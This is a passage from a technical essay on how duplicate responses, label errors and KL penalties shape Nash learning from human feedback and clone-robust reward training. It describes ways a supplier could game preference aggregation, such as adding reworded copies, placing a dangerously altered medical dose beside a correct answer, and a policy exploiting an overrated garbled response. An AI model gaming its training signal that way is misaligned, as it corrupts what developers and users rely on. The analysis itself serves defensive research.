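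A developer can use Delemazure's α for a simpler but more cautious check. If a share α of raters separates two copies, their win rates against any outsider differ by at most α. With several copies, take α to be the largest share that separates b from any other copy. If b then beats every outsider with more than 50% + α, the whole family does beat every outsider. For the three raters in 100, b would need more than 53%. For candidates as far apart as the closest pair in an average Scottish election, it would need more than 74%.

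When the responses already form a cycle and the margins are well above zero, small differences between near-duplicates have small effects on the lottery. In the running example scaled up to 100 raters, a beats b by 20 votes, b beats c by 60 and c beats a by 20, so the lottery assigns 60% to a and 20% each to b and c. If we add a version b′ that beats b by 20 votes and, like b, loses to a by 20, but beats c by 56 votes instead of 60, the lottery becomes 58.3% for a and 20.8% each for b′ and c. The win rate against c is two points lower for b′ than for b, and the probabilities of a and c each change by less than two points.

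Whether near-duplicates change the result depends on how the margins between different answers compare with the differences between copies of the same answer. A three-point difference between copies is harmless when the answer wins by 60 to 40, but can be decisive when it wins by 52 to 48. A developer cannot determine which case applies from similarity scores alone.

### Errors in the win rates

Even if two responses are exact clones, the data may not show it. Suppose 52% of all potential raters prefer an answer to a rival, and a developer collects 101 independent labels. There is about a 34% chance that most of the labels favor the rival, and with 1,001 labels the chance is still about 10%. If two copies of the answer are labeled separately, one may therefore appear to beat the rival while the other appears to lose to it.

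Shi and colleagues show that NLHF still picks the Condorcet winner when the learned win rates are wrong in size, as long as they put every majority on the right side. They present this as a sign of robustness, and for clear majorities it is. It offers little reassurance when a vote is close and the list of responses is long, because every direction has to be right. Their result for the Smith set also requires the estimates for x over y and y over x to add up to one. A judge that favours the response shown first breaks this condition unless the developer corrects for it.

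These errors can reward duplication. Suppose a truly beats b with 52%, and each pair gets 101 labels. With b alone, the error gives b the win about 34% of the time. Add an exact clone on which raters are evenly split. The family now has two chances at a lucky result against a:

- Both copies appear to beat a about 12% of the time, and the family gets everything.
- Both appear to lose about 43% of the time, and a gets everything.
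- In the remaining 45%, one copy appears to win and the other to lose. Half the time the copy that beats a also beats its twin, and the family again gets everything. The other half produces a cycle, in which the family gets about two thirds on average.

Together these give the family an expected share of about 49%, up from 34%, even though the new response is an exact clone and nobody has lied. The gain shrinks with more labels per pair. It also shrinks if the preference model gives similar responses similar estimates, because the copies then share their errors instead of having separate chances to beat a. A model that gave both copies identical estimates against a would remove the gain.

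Extra labels do not help if the wrong mix of people supplies them. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical groups, English and Spanish speakers, who compare three models. The English speakers' votes make the first model a Condorcet winner, and the Spanish speakers' votes form a cycle. With the margins in their example, a pool that is 49% English speakers gives the first and third models 49.5% each, while a pool that is 51% English speakers gives the first model 100%. The same shift could push one wording of an answer below 50% against a rival while another wording stays above 50%.

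The harm is limited, at least by the standard of majority preference. If every estimated margin is within a small distance of the true one, the resulting lottery cannot lose to any response by more than that distance. Suppose b′ in the 52% example was an exact clone of b, and its 49% against a was an estimation error. The mistaken lottery of 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 would still win at least 49.25% of comparisons against any single response. A defender of maximal lotteries could fairly say that moving the target between near-equals does little damage when a and b are two decent summaries. But when they are opposite answers to a contested political question, a quarter of users now get the other answer because of a slightly different wording that three raters in a hundred liked less.

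## How duplicates regain influence during training

Exact clones cannot gain probability under a maximal lottery, but practical NLHF adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, which is usually a model already trained to follow instructions. Anything that makes the reference policy more likely to produce an answer, including duplicates in its training data, therefore also affects the result of NLHF training.

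### The equilibrium with a penalty

The usual penalty is the KL divergence. It is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies are identical. In Munos and colleagues' version, each player's payoff is its win rate, minus t times its own divergence, plus t times its opponent's, where t is the strength of the penalty. They include the penalty because the preference model may be more accurate on the kind of responses the reference policy produces, and because the reference policy may be known to be safe. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same game.

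Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. To find it, suppose the opponent plays the equilibrium policy, and write w(y) for the win rate of response y against that policy. Moving a little probability from one response to another pays if the second has a higher value of

w(y) − t × log(probability of y / reference probability of y).

At the equilibrium no such move pays, so this quantity is the same for every response. Solving for the probability gives

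probability of y ∝ reference probability of y × exp(w(y) / t).

In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) state the same condition in logarithms and describe it as the target of Nash-MD and several later algorithms. They identify it as a quantal response equilibrium, an economics concept in which players choose better options more often, but not always.

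When the penalty is very strong, the equilibrium policy stays close to the reference policy, so w(y) is close to y's average win rate against the reference policy's responses. This average is a Borda score weighted by reference probability, and clones can change the result under the Borda rule. When the penalty is very weak, the equilibrium approaches a maximal lottery.

### Clones pool their reference probability

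Suppose b has several exact clones, and raters are evenly split between any two of them. The clones have the same win rate against every outside response and 50% against one another, so they have the same w. Their total probability is therefore proportional to exp(w/t) times the sum of their reference probabilities, as if they were one response with that sum as its reference probability.

Duplicates matter only if they raise the total probability that the reference policy gives their family. If the policy gives answer b a total probability of one half, the result is the same whether that half belongs to one wording or is spread over nine.

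Suppose 60% of raters prefer a to b, and t = 0.1. Then a's win rate against the equilibrium policy is 10 percentage points higher than b's, whatever the policy's mix of the two. The odds of a over b are the reference odds times exp(0.1/0.1), or about 2.7. With equal reference weights, a gets about 73% of the probability. If the list instead has ten equally weighted responses, nine of them copies of b, the reference odds are 1 to 9 and a gets about 23%, even though 60% of raters still prefer it to each copy.

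With t = 0.01, the factor is exp(10), or about 22,000, and a keeps more than 99.9% of the probability despite the nine copies. In general, if a beats b with a win rate of 1/2 + d, the copies of b get more than half the probability once their total reference weight is more than exp(d/t) times that of a. With t = 0.1, it takes three equally weighted copies to overcome a 60% majority and 21 to overcome an 80% majority. Because only the ratio of d to t matters, a penalty that is weak for one prompt can be strong for another. If a wins by only 51% to 49%, the nine copies reduce its probability to 23% even at t = 0.01.

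The effect is more complicated when preferences form a cycle. The next table gives the probabilities of a, b and c in the running example, where 60% of raters prefer a to b, 80% prefer b to c and 60% prefer c to a. Every response has the same reference weight, and raters are evenly split between the copies of b.

| Penalty | b alone | Nine copies of b |
|---|---|---|
| t = 0.1 | 44%, 39%, 17% | 22%, 77%, 1% |
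| t = 0.01 | 60%, 22%, 18% | 63%, 23%, 14% |
| none | 60%, 20%, 20% | 60%, 20%, 20% |

At t = 0.1, the copies double b's share and almost eliminate c, which loses heavily to them. At t = 0.01, they hardly help b. Most of the share c loses goes to a, because c is the only response that beats a.

If raters prefer some clones to others, the family gets less probability than the sum suggests. In the earlier example with two responses and t = 0.1, suppose the reference policy puts half of its probability on a and a quarter each on b and b′. If 90% of raters prefer b to b′, a gets 75% instead of 73%. This is because the reference policy puts a quarter of its probability on a wording that raters dislike, and moving away from it incurs part of the penalty.

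### How a family gains reference probability

The clearest case is a uniform reference over a list of candidate responses, as in the examples above, because each new entry adds weight to its family. A system that chooses among a fixed set of drafts might use such a reference, and anyone who can submit drafts can exploit it.

A language model has no such list. Its reference probabilities come from earlier training, so a supplier would have to add the duplicates there. If many of the example answers in that training are versions of b, the model may learn to give b nine times in ten. With a penalty of t = 0.1, b would then keep more than half of the probability unless at least 72% of raters preferred a. This can happen without anyone intending it, because language models often favour one answer heavily, as with the dominant metaphor for time that Schaeffer and colleagues found. The penalty then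 helps keep that answer likely even when raters prefer another.

Adding comparisons that involve a new copy of b to the preference data changes the preference model, but it does not make the reference policy more likely to write b. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly those responses that the reference policy can produce, so a copy that the reference policy would never write gets zero probability.

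Whether clones pool their reference probability also depends on the form of the penalty. *RSPO* (2025) extends the game to any convex penalty. Clones still pool under penalties that depend on the ratio between each response's new and reference probabilities, such as the chi-squared divergence. Under a penalty on the squared difference between the two probabilities, each response's probability moves by a fixed amount for a given advantage in win rate, so splitting an answer into more wordings changes its total probability even if the reference total stays the same.

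### Why not use a very weak penalty

A weak penalty nearly restores clone invariance, but it also makes it easier for the model to exploit mistakes in the preference model. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain garbled response once in a million responses, and the preference model wrongly predicts that 70% of raters would prefer it to any normal response. At t = 0.1, the equilibrium policy produces it about seven times in a million. Lowering t to 0.01, the same change that protected a against nine copies of b, raises the rate to 99.8%.

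The penalty also makes the result less sensitive to individual votes. In a 501 to 500 vote, switching one vote moves all of a maximal lottery's probability to the other response. With t = 0.1 and equal reference weights, the same switch only reduces the winner's probability from 50.1% to 49.9%. Near-copies with slightly different win rates also have less effect on the result.

Hilbe (2010), in *Equilibrium notions and framing effects*, proves that smoothness of this kind conflicts with immunity to duplicates. He considers rules that predict how a player will act from the payoffs of a two-player game. No such rule can satisfy all three of these conditions:

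- Its result changes smoothly with the payoffs (it is differentiable).
- Duplicating one of the opponent's options does not change the result.
- An option that is worse than another in every case never comes out on top.

The proof starts with three identical copies of one of the opponent's options. Raising the player's payoff slightly against the third copy leaves two distinct options, the original and the improved one. Raising it by the same amount against both the second and third copies leaves the same two distinct options. A rule immune to duplicates must give the same result in both cases, so the change against the second copy had no effect. Repeating the argument shows that no payoff has any effect, which contradicts the third condition.

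In Hilbe's example game, two players earn more by coordinating on a high option than on a low one, and one of them also has a safe option. Listing the safe option twice switches the predicted outcome from high to low. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) traces the general problem to the economist Gérard Debreu, who described it in 1960.

The theorem applies to rules that use only the payoffs, such as a penalty towards a uniform reference policy. A penalised equilibrium can be smooth and still ignore some duplicates if its reference policy divides a fixed amount of probability among the wordings of an answer, because the reference policy then adds information about which responses belong together.

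### One algorithm, round by round

Iterative Nash Policy Optimization, the method of Zhang and colleagues, shows where duplicates enter in practice. It starts with the reference policy and repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes pairs of responses to each prompt.
2. A preference model, or another judge, picks the better response in each pair.
3. Training adjusts the model so that winners become likelier relative to losers by a set amount, with one penalty for leaving the reference policy and another for leaving the current policy.

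The second penalty keeps each round's change small. If r is its strength, an exact update gives

new probability of y ∝ (reference probability)^(t/r) × (current probability)^(1 − t/r) × exp(win rate against the current policy / r).

When the new and current policies are the same, r cancels out and the formula becomes the equilibrium condition above. The method never has to compute the win rates. If a beats b in 60% of their pairs, training pushes a up six times for every four times it pushes b up, so the net effect matches the difference in win rates.

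Duplicates first affect which pairs are sampled. If copies of b make up 90% of the current model's responses, 81% of the pairs compare two copies of b, 1% compare a with itself and only 18% compare a with b. So 100 pairs give about 18 useful verdicts, instead of 50 if a and b were equally common. If a's true win rate against b is 60%, a fails to win a majority of 18 verdicts 26% of the time, compared with 10% for 50 verdicts.

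Duplicates also give b a larger starting share, which takes time to remove even when the win rates are exact. For example, when t = 0.01, r = 0.1, and a beats nine equally weighted copies of b by 60% to 40%, a's equilibrium share is more than 99.9%. But after three exact rounds, the number that Zhang and colleagues ran, its share is only 63%, compared with 94% if b had no copies. It takes eleven rounds to reach 99%. These settings are illustrative, but they show that a short training run can leave duplicates with much more influence than they would have at equilibrium.

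Training to convergence removes the effects of sampling and of the head start, because the equilibrium does not depend on how often training compared two copies or on the model's starting point. The effect of the reference probabilities remains, because the equilibrium depends on them.

### Averages and last rounds

Many convergence theorems do not apply to the final model. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPO, the method used in the colour experiment of Maura-Rivero and colleagues. In its theoretical version, SPO starts from a uniform policy and has no penalty. The general guarantee covers the average of the policies from all rounds. With m responses and T rounds, the distance between this average and a maximal lottery shrinks at least as fast as √(log m / T). Copies increase m, but m enters the bound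 only through its logarithm, so going from two responses to ten requires 3.3 times as many rounds for the same guarantee.

The average over all rounds also includes the early ones, when the copies were common. Suppose each round raises the odds of a over b by about 10%. After 200 rounds, the last policy almost never gives b, with or without copies. In the average, however, b has a probability of about 12% if it started with nine copies and 4% if it started with one.

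Storing and mixing hundreds of large models is impractical, so developers use a single one. The practical version of SPO returns the policy that does best on validation data, and Zhang and colleagues use the last policy. A theorem about the average does not cover either choice, because the individual policies may keep circling the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a penalty of strength t, the last policy of Nash-MD converges. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8/(t²(T + 1)). This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds at t = 0.1 and 800,000 at t = 0.01. Actual training may converge much faster than this worst-case bound, but the guarantee is weakest for the weak penalties that would make clones harmless.

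Nash-MD's convergence bound does not depend on how small the reference probabilities are. Munos and colleagues contrast it with a related method whose guaranteed speed depends on the inverse of the smallest reference probability. Splitting an answer into many rare wordings lowers that minimum, so duplicates can slow convergence under such a guarantee even if they leave the equilibrium unchanged.

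All these bounds assume exact win rates. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analyse training with finite batches of noisy verdicts. They prove that the last policy of a simple self-play method converges with high probability, but the batches have to grow during training because the best reply to the model keeps changing. Halving the error takes about four times as many comparisons for a single prompt, and about sixteen times as many for many prompts.

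Their proof also requires the penalty to exceed a threshold, which in the simplest case depends on the smallest reference probability. They don't know whether the threshold is a real limit or a weakness of the proof, but in their simulated games with a small t, the policy did not improve steadily. A developer who weakens the penalty to neutralise clones may therefore make training less stable.

The proposed remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second penalty that ties the model to a slowly updated copy of itself, which removes the threshold from the proof. In a test with Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, a judge preferred Nash Prox to the simpler self-play method in 56% of comparisons. The extra penalty disappears as the copy catches up with the model, so the equilibrium is unchanged and duplicates in the reference policy keep their influence.

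Theorists are still working out what happens when each round yields only sampled verdicts. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reports that few such results exist for the last round. At the rate in its title, halving the error takes sixteen times as many rounds. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) studies a case closer to self-play training, where the algorithm can record both players' responses.

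### Tests with duplicates and false labels

No published experiment appears to have added clones to penalised Nash training and measured the result. The colour experiment included a pair of clones but no penalty, so it could not have shown the effect of reference probabilities. A direct test would need few resources. Someone could train two reference models that give answer b 50% and 90% of the time, run NLHF on both with the same comparisons, and check whether the share of answer a is near 73% and 23% respectively at t = 0.1.

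*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment, which concerns evaluation rather than training. It ranks 17 language models using a game in which one player chooses the prompt and two others choose models. To select one equilibrium, the method starts with a strong pull towards a uniform policy and gradually weakens it. Adding redundant prompts chosen to hurt the top model changed the rankings, even though the pull had almost vanished by the end. Three-player games can have many equilibria, and the starting point affects which one the method reaches. Adjusting the starting point for similarity between prompts kept the rankings stable.

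Clones can also regain influence in training methods with more than two players, such as *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025). If each player's payoff is their average win rate against the others, and all of them use the same policy, the equilibrium condition is the same as with two players, so clones still pool their reference probability. This may not hold for other payoffs. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) notes that equilibrium-based ratings ignore clones in two-player zero-sum games but are not guaranteed to with more players. Convergence is also less certain, since *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) reports that no general theorem guarantees that self-play reaches an equilibrium in its games with more than two players.

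The evidence on false labels is limited to random errors. Swamy and colleagues flipped labels at random in simulated robot-control tasks. SPO did about as well as a method with a reward model in some tasks and noticeably worse in others. They attribute the worse results to SPO's lack of a learned reward model, which would average out the errors.

The running example suggests that a penalty can also change a rater's incentive to lie. Under a maximal lottery, a rater who ranks the responses b, c, a always gains by falsely reporting a preference for c over b. With the penalty, at t = 0.1 and equal reference weights, the same lie lowers the chance of b from 39% to 33% and raises that of c from 17% to 33%. The rater then gains only if they value c more than about a third as much as b, with a valued at zero.

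## Training and evaluation methods built to resist duplicates

A developer who can tell which responses resemble each other can try to cancel the effect of duplicates by giving less weight to responses with many close neighbours during reward-model training. Researchers who rank finished models face the same problem with near-identical models and prompts, and some of their solutions could also help in training.

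### Less weight for crowded responses

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define what it would mean for reward-model training to ignore near-duplicates. A training method is robust to approximate clones if, for any list of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response x′ within ε of an existing response x changes no existing response's reward by more than δ, and x′ gets a reward within δ of x's. The definition assumes representative data, in which the observed win rates match those of the whole population of raters. With noisier data, comparisons that involve a copy carry new information, so the rewards ought to change.

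This is stricter than Tideman's criterion because every reward has to stay stable, not just the winner. It is also more lenient, because a tiny change in rewards can still reverse the order of two nearly tied responses. That leniency is why it can be achieved even though majority rules cannot pass Delemazure's strict test.

Ordinary reward-model training fails the definition even when the copy is exact. In the paper's example, 40% of raters tend to rank three responses a, b, c, 30% tend to rank them c, a, b, and 30% b, c, a. All raters sometimes choose the response they like less, as the Bradley–Terry formula allows. Response a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. If each response counts as tying with itself, the average win rates are 53% for a, 50% for b and 47% for c. Adding an exact copy of c changes them to 51%, 53.5% and 48%, so b overtakes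 a. A maximal lottery gives a and c about 42% each and b 15%, with or without the copy.

The proposed remedy gives each response a weight w and chooses the rewards that minimise

−Σ w(x) w(y) P(x over y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)².

The first sum runs over all pairs and measures how badly the rewards fit the votes, using the logistic function σ to turn a difference in rewards into a predicted win rate. The second part, with strength λ, keeps the rewards from growing without limit. If every weight equals one, this is ordinary regularised maximum likelihood.

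To set the weights, the developer represents each response as a point in space, usually with a text embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. Suppose the space is a square and three responses lie at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 37.5%, 25% and 37.5%. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) lowers the first two weights to 34% and 24%. The copy gets 39.5% and the original 2.5%, for a total of 42%, not much more than the 37.5% the original had alone.

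The copy gets nearly all of the pair's weight because it lies between the original and the rest of the square. If it lay exactly on the corner, the two would split the weight evenly. So as the copy moves away from the original, the pair's total weight changes smoothly, but each member's weight jumps. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud, 2025) studies such weights in general, including when an adversary chooses the points. It requires the weights to be symmetric, continuous and clone-proof, and proposes a way to construct them in Euclidean space.

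### The conditions for stable rewards

Procaccia and colleagues prove that weighted training is robust to approximate clones if the data are representative and include every pair on the list, and if each rater's rewards for two responses differ by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the responses.

The proof turns the old training problem into the new one in three steps. First, it adjusts the weights of the existing responses slightly. Then it splits the weight of x between x and x′ as if they were identical, which changes no rewards. Finally, it replaces the win rates copied from x with the true win rates of x′. The first and last steps have little effect if the two responses are close, and the rewards change at most roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance between them.

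A case study tests the method on answers to a single request, "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote descriptions focused on romance, art or food, and also simulated the raters. The types of rater were in the same proportions as in the theoretical example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. One dataset contained 1,000 comparisons of these descriptions. A second dataset of the same size added a fourth category, restaurants, which closely resembles food.

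Procaccia and colleagues trained small neural networks on the embeddings and averaged the results over 20 runs. With ordinary training, romance had the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, as the theory predicts. With weighted training, the average rewards were roughly the same in both datasets, and romance remained first. This held for two definitions of the space of possible responses.

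The experiment usefully departs from the theory in that each description appeared in only one comparison. But it used a single prompt, with preferences chosen to make the problem appear, and Procaccia and colleagues say that it doesn't show how common the problem is. The experiment also ended with the reward model, so it doesn't show how a language model trained on those rewards would answer.

### Stable rewards do not mean majority winners

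Weighted training ranks responses by their average win rate, with each opponent counted in proportion to its weight. It is therefore still a kind of Borda rule and can fail to rank a Condorcet winner first. In the colour example, two of five raters rank red, green, blue, and the other three rank blue, red, green. Blue beats both other colours, but red can still have the higher weighted average. In the table, each separate point in the embedding space is assumed to get an equal weight, which responses at that point share equally.

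| Responses on the list | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only | 45% | 55% |
| With green, far from both | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| With green, at the same point as red | 57.5% | 55% |
| With green, at the same point as blue | 60% | 57.5% |

Adding green puts red ahead wherever green lies. Red and green are exact clones in the voting sense, but all five raters prefer red, so their rewards aren't similar and the theorem doesn't cover this case. A supplier who wanted red to win could add a copy of it with an obvious spelling mistake. The mistake would barely change the embedding, but every rater would rank the copy below the original.

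A stable reward can also be consistently wrong. Suppose a third of all votes favour a over b. This could happen because every rater leans towards b by two to one, or because half the raters almost always choose b while the other half lean towards a by two to one. The votes are the same in both populations, but the average reward of b is far higher in the second. Procaccia and colleagues prove that such cases prevent any method from always recovering the average reward from pairwise votes, even with unlimited data.

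### Lotteries for uncertain win rates

Khalaf and colleagues keep the maximal lottery but allow for doubt about the win rates. They evaluate existing models and do not train new ones, so the candidates are language models and the lottery picks out a group of strong ones. The evaluator specifies a set of plausible tables of margins. A robust lottery p is one that achieves

max over p of min over M of min over q of the expected margin of p against q under M,

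where M is any table in the set and q is any opposing lottery. If the set contains only one table, the result is an ordinary maximal lottery.

In their example with English and Spanish speakers, every majority is 80% to 20%. Among English speakers, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1. If the evaluator knows nothing about the mix of languages, the robust lottery gives model 1 a probability of 2/3 and model 2 a probability of 1/3. The lottery wins at least 40% of comparisons in either group against any opponent, while model 1 alone would win only 20% against model 3 among Spanish speakers. Both groups prefer model 1 to model 2, but the lottery includes model 2 because both groups prefer it to model 3.

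Evaluators usually know the mix of groups approximately, so Khalaf and colleagues let up to a share ρ of the total weight move between groups. The robust lottery can be found with a linear program whose size grows in proportion to the number of models times the number of groups.

The theorem on weaker copies requires that, in every plausible table, a copy does no better than the original against any opponent. This condition fails if the evaluator lets each win rate vary separately. Suppose raters are evenly split between a and b, and each win rate could be off by up to two points. The robust lottery then gives each response 1/2. If an exact clone of b is added and each pair still has its own separate error, the lottery gives each of the three responses 1/3, because any of them might beat both of the others. The combined share of b and its clone is then 2/3, up from 1/2 for b alone. To keep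 the protection, the evaluator has to rule out tables in which the copy beats the original.

The main experiment uses 37,109 votes on 23 models from LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. It groups the votes by the language of the prompt (English, Polish, Russian or Chinese). The ordinary maximal lottery put most of its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger values of ρ added other models, including o3 and Llama 4 Maverick, which raised the lowest win rate of any group and modestly lowered the win rates of the groups that did best. The difference between win rates on the votes used for the calculation and on new votes fell from about six percentage points to two. The results showed a similar trade-off on HUMAINE, a dataset that also records raters' ethnic groups.

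Some of the group results are based on very few votes. Gemini 2.0 Flash versus Claude Opus 4 was one of the pairs on which the language groups disagreed most, but it had only 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and five Chinese. The paper's formula for choosing ρ accounts for chance error in the mix of groups, but it treats the win rates within each group as known. A ρ of about 0.025 would be enough here to cover the error in the mix at 95% confidence. The experiments add no clones, so only the proof supports the claim of clone protection.

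### Equilibria that do not depend on the number of copies

A game can have several equilibria, and the rule for choosing one can bring clone dependence back. A common rule is to choose the equilibrium with the highest Shannon entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as possible. If raters are evenly split between a and b, every mix of the two is a maximal lottery, and the entropy rule gives each 50%. If the list has nine copies of b instead of one, the rule gives each of the ten responses 10%, so the copies of b get 90% in total. The set of maximal lotteries still allows any division between a and the copies of b, but the division the rule selects depends on the number of copies.

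Liu and colleagues faced this problem in their three-player game for ranking language models. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel" who challenges the king, each pick a model. The king does well if its model gives the better answer, and the prompt player does well if the two answers differ clearly in quality. The rebel loses whenever it picks the same model as the king, which discourages both from relying on a single favourite.

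To choose an equilibrium, they replace Shannon entropy with a measure that they call affinity entropy. In the version they use for this purpose, it is

H(x) = 1 − Σ (Ux)ᵢ²,

where x lists the probabilities and U is a table of similarities, with each column scaled so that its squares add up to one. When the only similar options are exact clones, H is simply one minus the sum of the squared family totals. It is highest when every family has the same total, however many members each has and however they divide it. In the example with nine copies of b, a gets 50% again.

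The exact guarantee does not extend to near-duplicates, but their effect is limited. With a, b and one near-copy of b, the share of a is 33% if b and its near-copy have a similarity of 0, about 47% at 0.5, and 49.9% at 0.9. Even exact copies can have a small effect if the original partly resembles another option. Suppose a and b have a similarity of 0.5 and c resembles neither. The measure then gives c a share of 47.4%, and adding one exact copy of b raises this to 47.6%. No number of copies can raise it above 50%.

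Two prompts count as similar if they produce nearly the same payoffs for every pair of models, regardless of wording. Liu and colleagues started with 500 prompts and added copies of those on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies added, the model had fallen well below first place in the Elo ratings, but it stayed first in the new ratings even with 500. Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge, so its high rank may partly reflect a preference for its own answers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. That doesn't affect the test of whether copies change the ranking.

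*Deviation Ratings*, by an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, avoids having to choose an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a combination of moves for all the players, and no player would do better on average by ignoring the mediator and always making the same move. A model's rating is the average change in payoff for a player who ignored the mediator and always picked that model, which is zero or negative at an equilibrium. *Deviation Ratings* makes the largest of these changes as small as possible, fixes the ratings that cannot go lower, and repeats this for the rest.

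Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the ratings, because it only repeats an existing condition and gives the mediator more ways to produce the same payoffs. Several equilibria may remain at the end, but they all give the same ratings. Adding an exact mix of existing options also leaves the other ratings unchanged.

With two players and a table of margins, the rating is each response's average margin against the maximal lottery. In the five-rater running example, a, b and c all get zero, even though the lottery gives a three times the probability of either b or c. Response d, which beats b and c by one vote each and loses to a by one vote, gets −0.2. On LiveBench, an 18-task benchmark, four models tied for first place in 2024, one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each was strong on different tasks, so a simple average would rank them by how many tasks of each kind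 the benchmark happened to include.

Ignoring repeated prompts is not always desirable. If half of all users want help with emails, many similar email prompts reflect real demand, and an evaluator may want them to count. Liu and colleagues note that voting theory includes protections against duplicate candidates but none that would discard a vote because it resembles another.

### Removing duplicates before training

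Merging copies before training is simpler than any of these methods. Procaccia and colleagues point out that ordinary reward-model training becomes independent of exact clones if the developer first combines the data of responses with identical embeddings. For near-copies, the developer has to set a similarity cut-off, and a response just outside it still counts in full. Merging therefore cannot meet Procaccia and colleagues' definition of robustness to approximate clones.

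A developer can delete all but one of the copies or pool their votes. With deletion, the result can depend on which copy remains. In the earlier example, b beats a with 52%, but its near-copy b′ gets only 49%. Pooling the votes gives b and b′ a combined win rate of 50.5% if both have the same number of labels. If b′ has more than twice as many labels as b, the combined rate drops below 50%, so a supplier could change the winner by collecting more honest labels on the weaker wording. Giving each wording equal weight prevents this, but the result then depends on how many wordings there are. For example, three wordings at 49% and one at 52% average 49.75%.

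The methods differ most in the information they need.

| Method | What the developer must know | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merging before training | Which responses count as the same | A similarity check for each response, and lost distinctions if the check is wrong |
| Weighted reward training | The distance between responses and the space of possible responses | An embedding for each response, and new weights whenever the list changes |
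| Robust lottery | Win rates within each group and how far the mix might shift | Enough votes on each pair in every group |
| Affinity entropy | Results for every prompt and pair of models | About 544,000 verdicts for 17 models and 500 prompts, at eight per pair |
| Deviation ratings | Payoffs for every combination of moves | A full table of results and up to one linear program for each model or prompt a player can choose |

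The last two methods suit a fixed list of models better than the responses of a model in training. A language model constantly writes new responses, and most of them are never compared with more than one other response.

### How a supplier could mislead a similarity measure

Raters may see two responses as equivalent while an embedding places them far apart, for example because one is a table and the other a paragraph. Each then gets nearly as much weight as an independent answer. In the example with a, b and c, a supplier who wants b to get the highest reward can add such versions of c. If a and b split the remaining weight equally, b gets the highest reward once c and its versions have more than 42.5% of the total weight. Their share starts at a third, and adding one version that gets a full share raises it to a half.

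The choice of space matters too. Procaccia and colleagues show that weighted training approximates what ordinary training would do if the list contained every possible response and each had the same votes as its nearest neighbour on the actual list. The weights therefore replace the supplier's mix of responses with an even spread over a space the developer chose. In their case study, one such space was a cube with up to 1,500 dimensions, and they note that much of it may not correspond to any reasonable answer. An unusual response could get a large weight just because it borders a large empty region.

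The opposite attack places a bad response close to a good one. Changing one digit in a medical answer can turn a safe dose into a dangerous one while barely changing the embedding. Suppose the correct answer b gets 60% of the votes against a, and the altered version gets 20%. If a filter merges the two and pools equal numbers of votes, the merged answer gets 40%, so a wins. Weighted training keeps their votes separate, but the altered version takes some of b's weight, so a's losses to b count for less. The smoothness condition fails in both cases because raters judge two nearby responses very differently.

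A similarity measure based on results is harder to manipulate, since rewording a prompt doesn't help unless it also changes how the models perform. But Liu and colleagues average the differences over all pairs of models equally, so a supplier could look for prompts that hurt the same strong model but produce varied results among weak ones. Those prompts would seem less alike than they are in the comparisons that matter. Random error can also make prompts seem less alike, because two identical prompts can get different verdicts.

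A developer could merge responses only if their texts are close and their win rates agree within the margin of error. This would keep the response with the altered dose separate, provided that both versions had enough labels. It would not merge copies that are worded differently.

### Similarity weights for the reference policy

In Nash training with a penalty, duplicates regain influence through the reference policy. Liu and colleagues correct the same kind of problem in evaluation by changing the policy that their method pulls each player towards. It can be inferred from the equilibrium formula that the same change could work for a language model, but they did not test this.

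Let F(y) be the total reference probability of all responses in the same family as y. Dividing each response's reference probability by F(y), then rescaling so the probabilities add up to one, gives every family the same total. The developer would not need to train a new reference model, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of the reference probability, and subtracting t × log F(y) from the payoff of y therefore has the same effect.

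The full correction goes too far, because the reference policy's low probabilities also keep bad responses rare. The table shows the results of several versions of the correction on two earlier examples, with t = 0.1. In the first, 60% of raters prefer a to b, but the reference policy assigns only 10% probability to a. In the second, the policy produces a garbled response once in a million times, and the preference model overrates it. All normal responses count as one family, and raters are evenly split between members of the same family.

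| Correction | Chance of a | Chance of the garbled response |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.0007% |
| Divide by the square root of F | 48% | 0.7% |
| Divide by F | 73% | 88% |
| Divide by F or by 0.001, whichever is larger | 73% | 0.7% |

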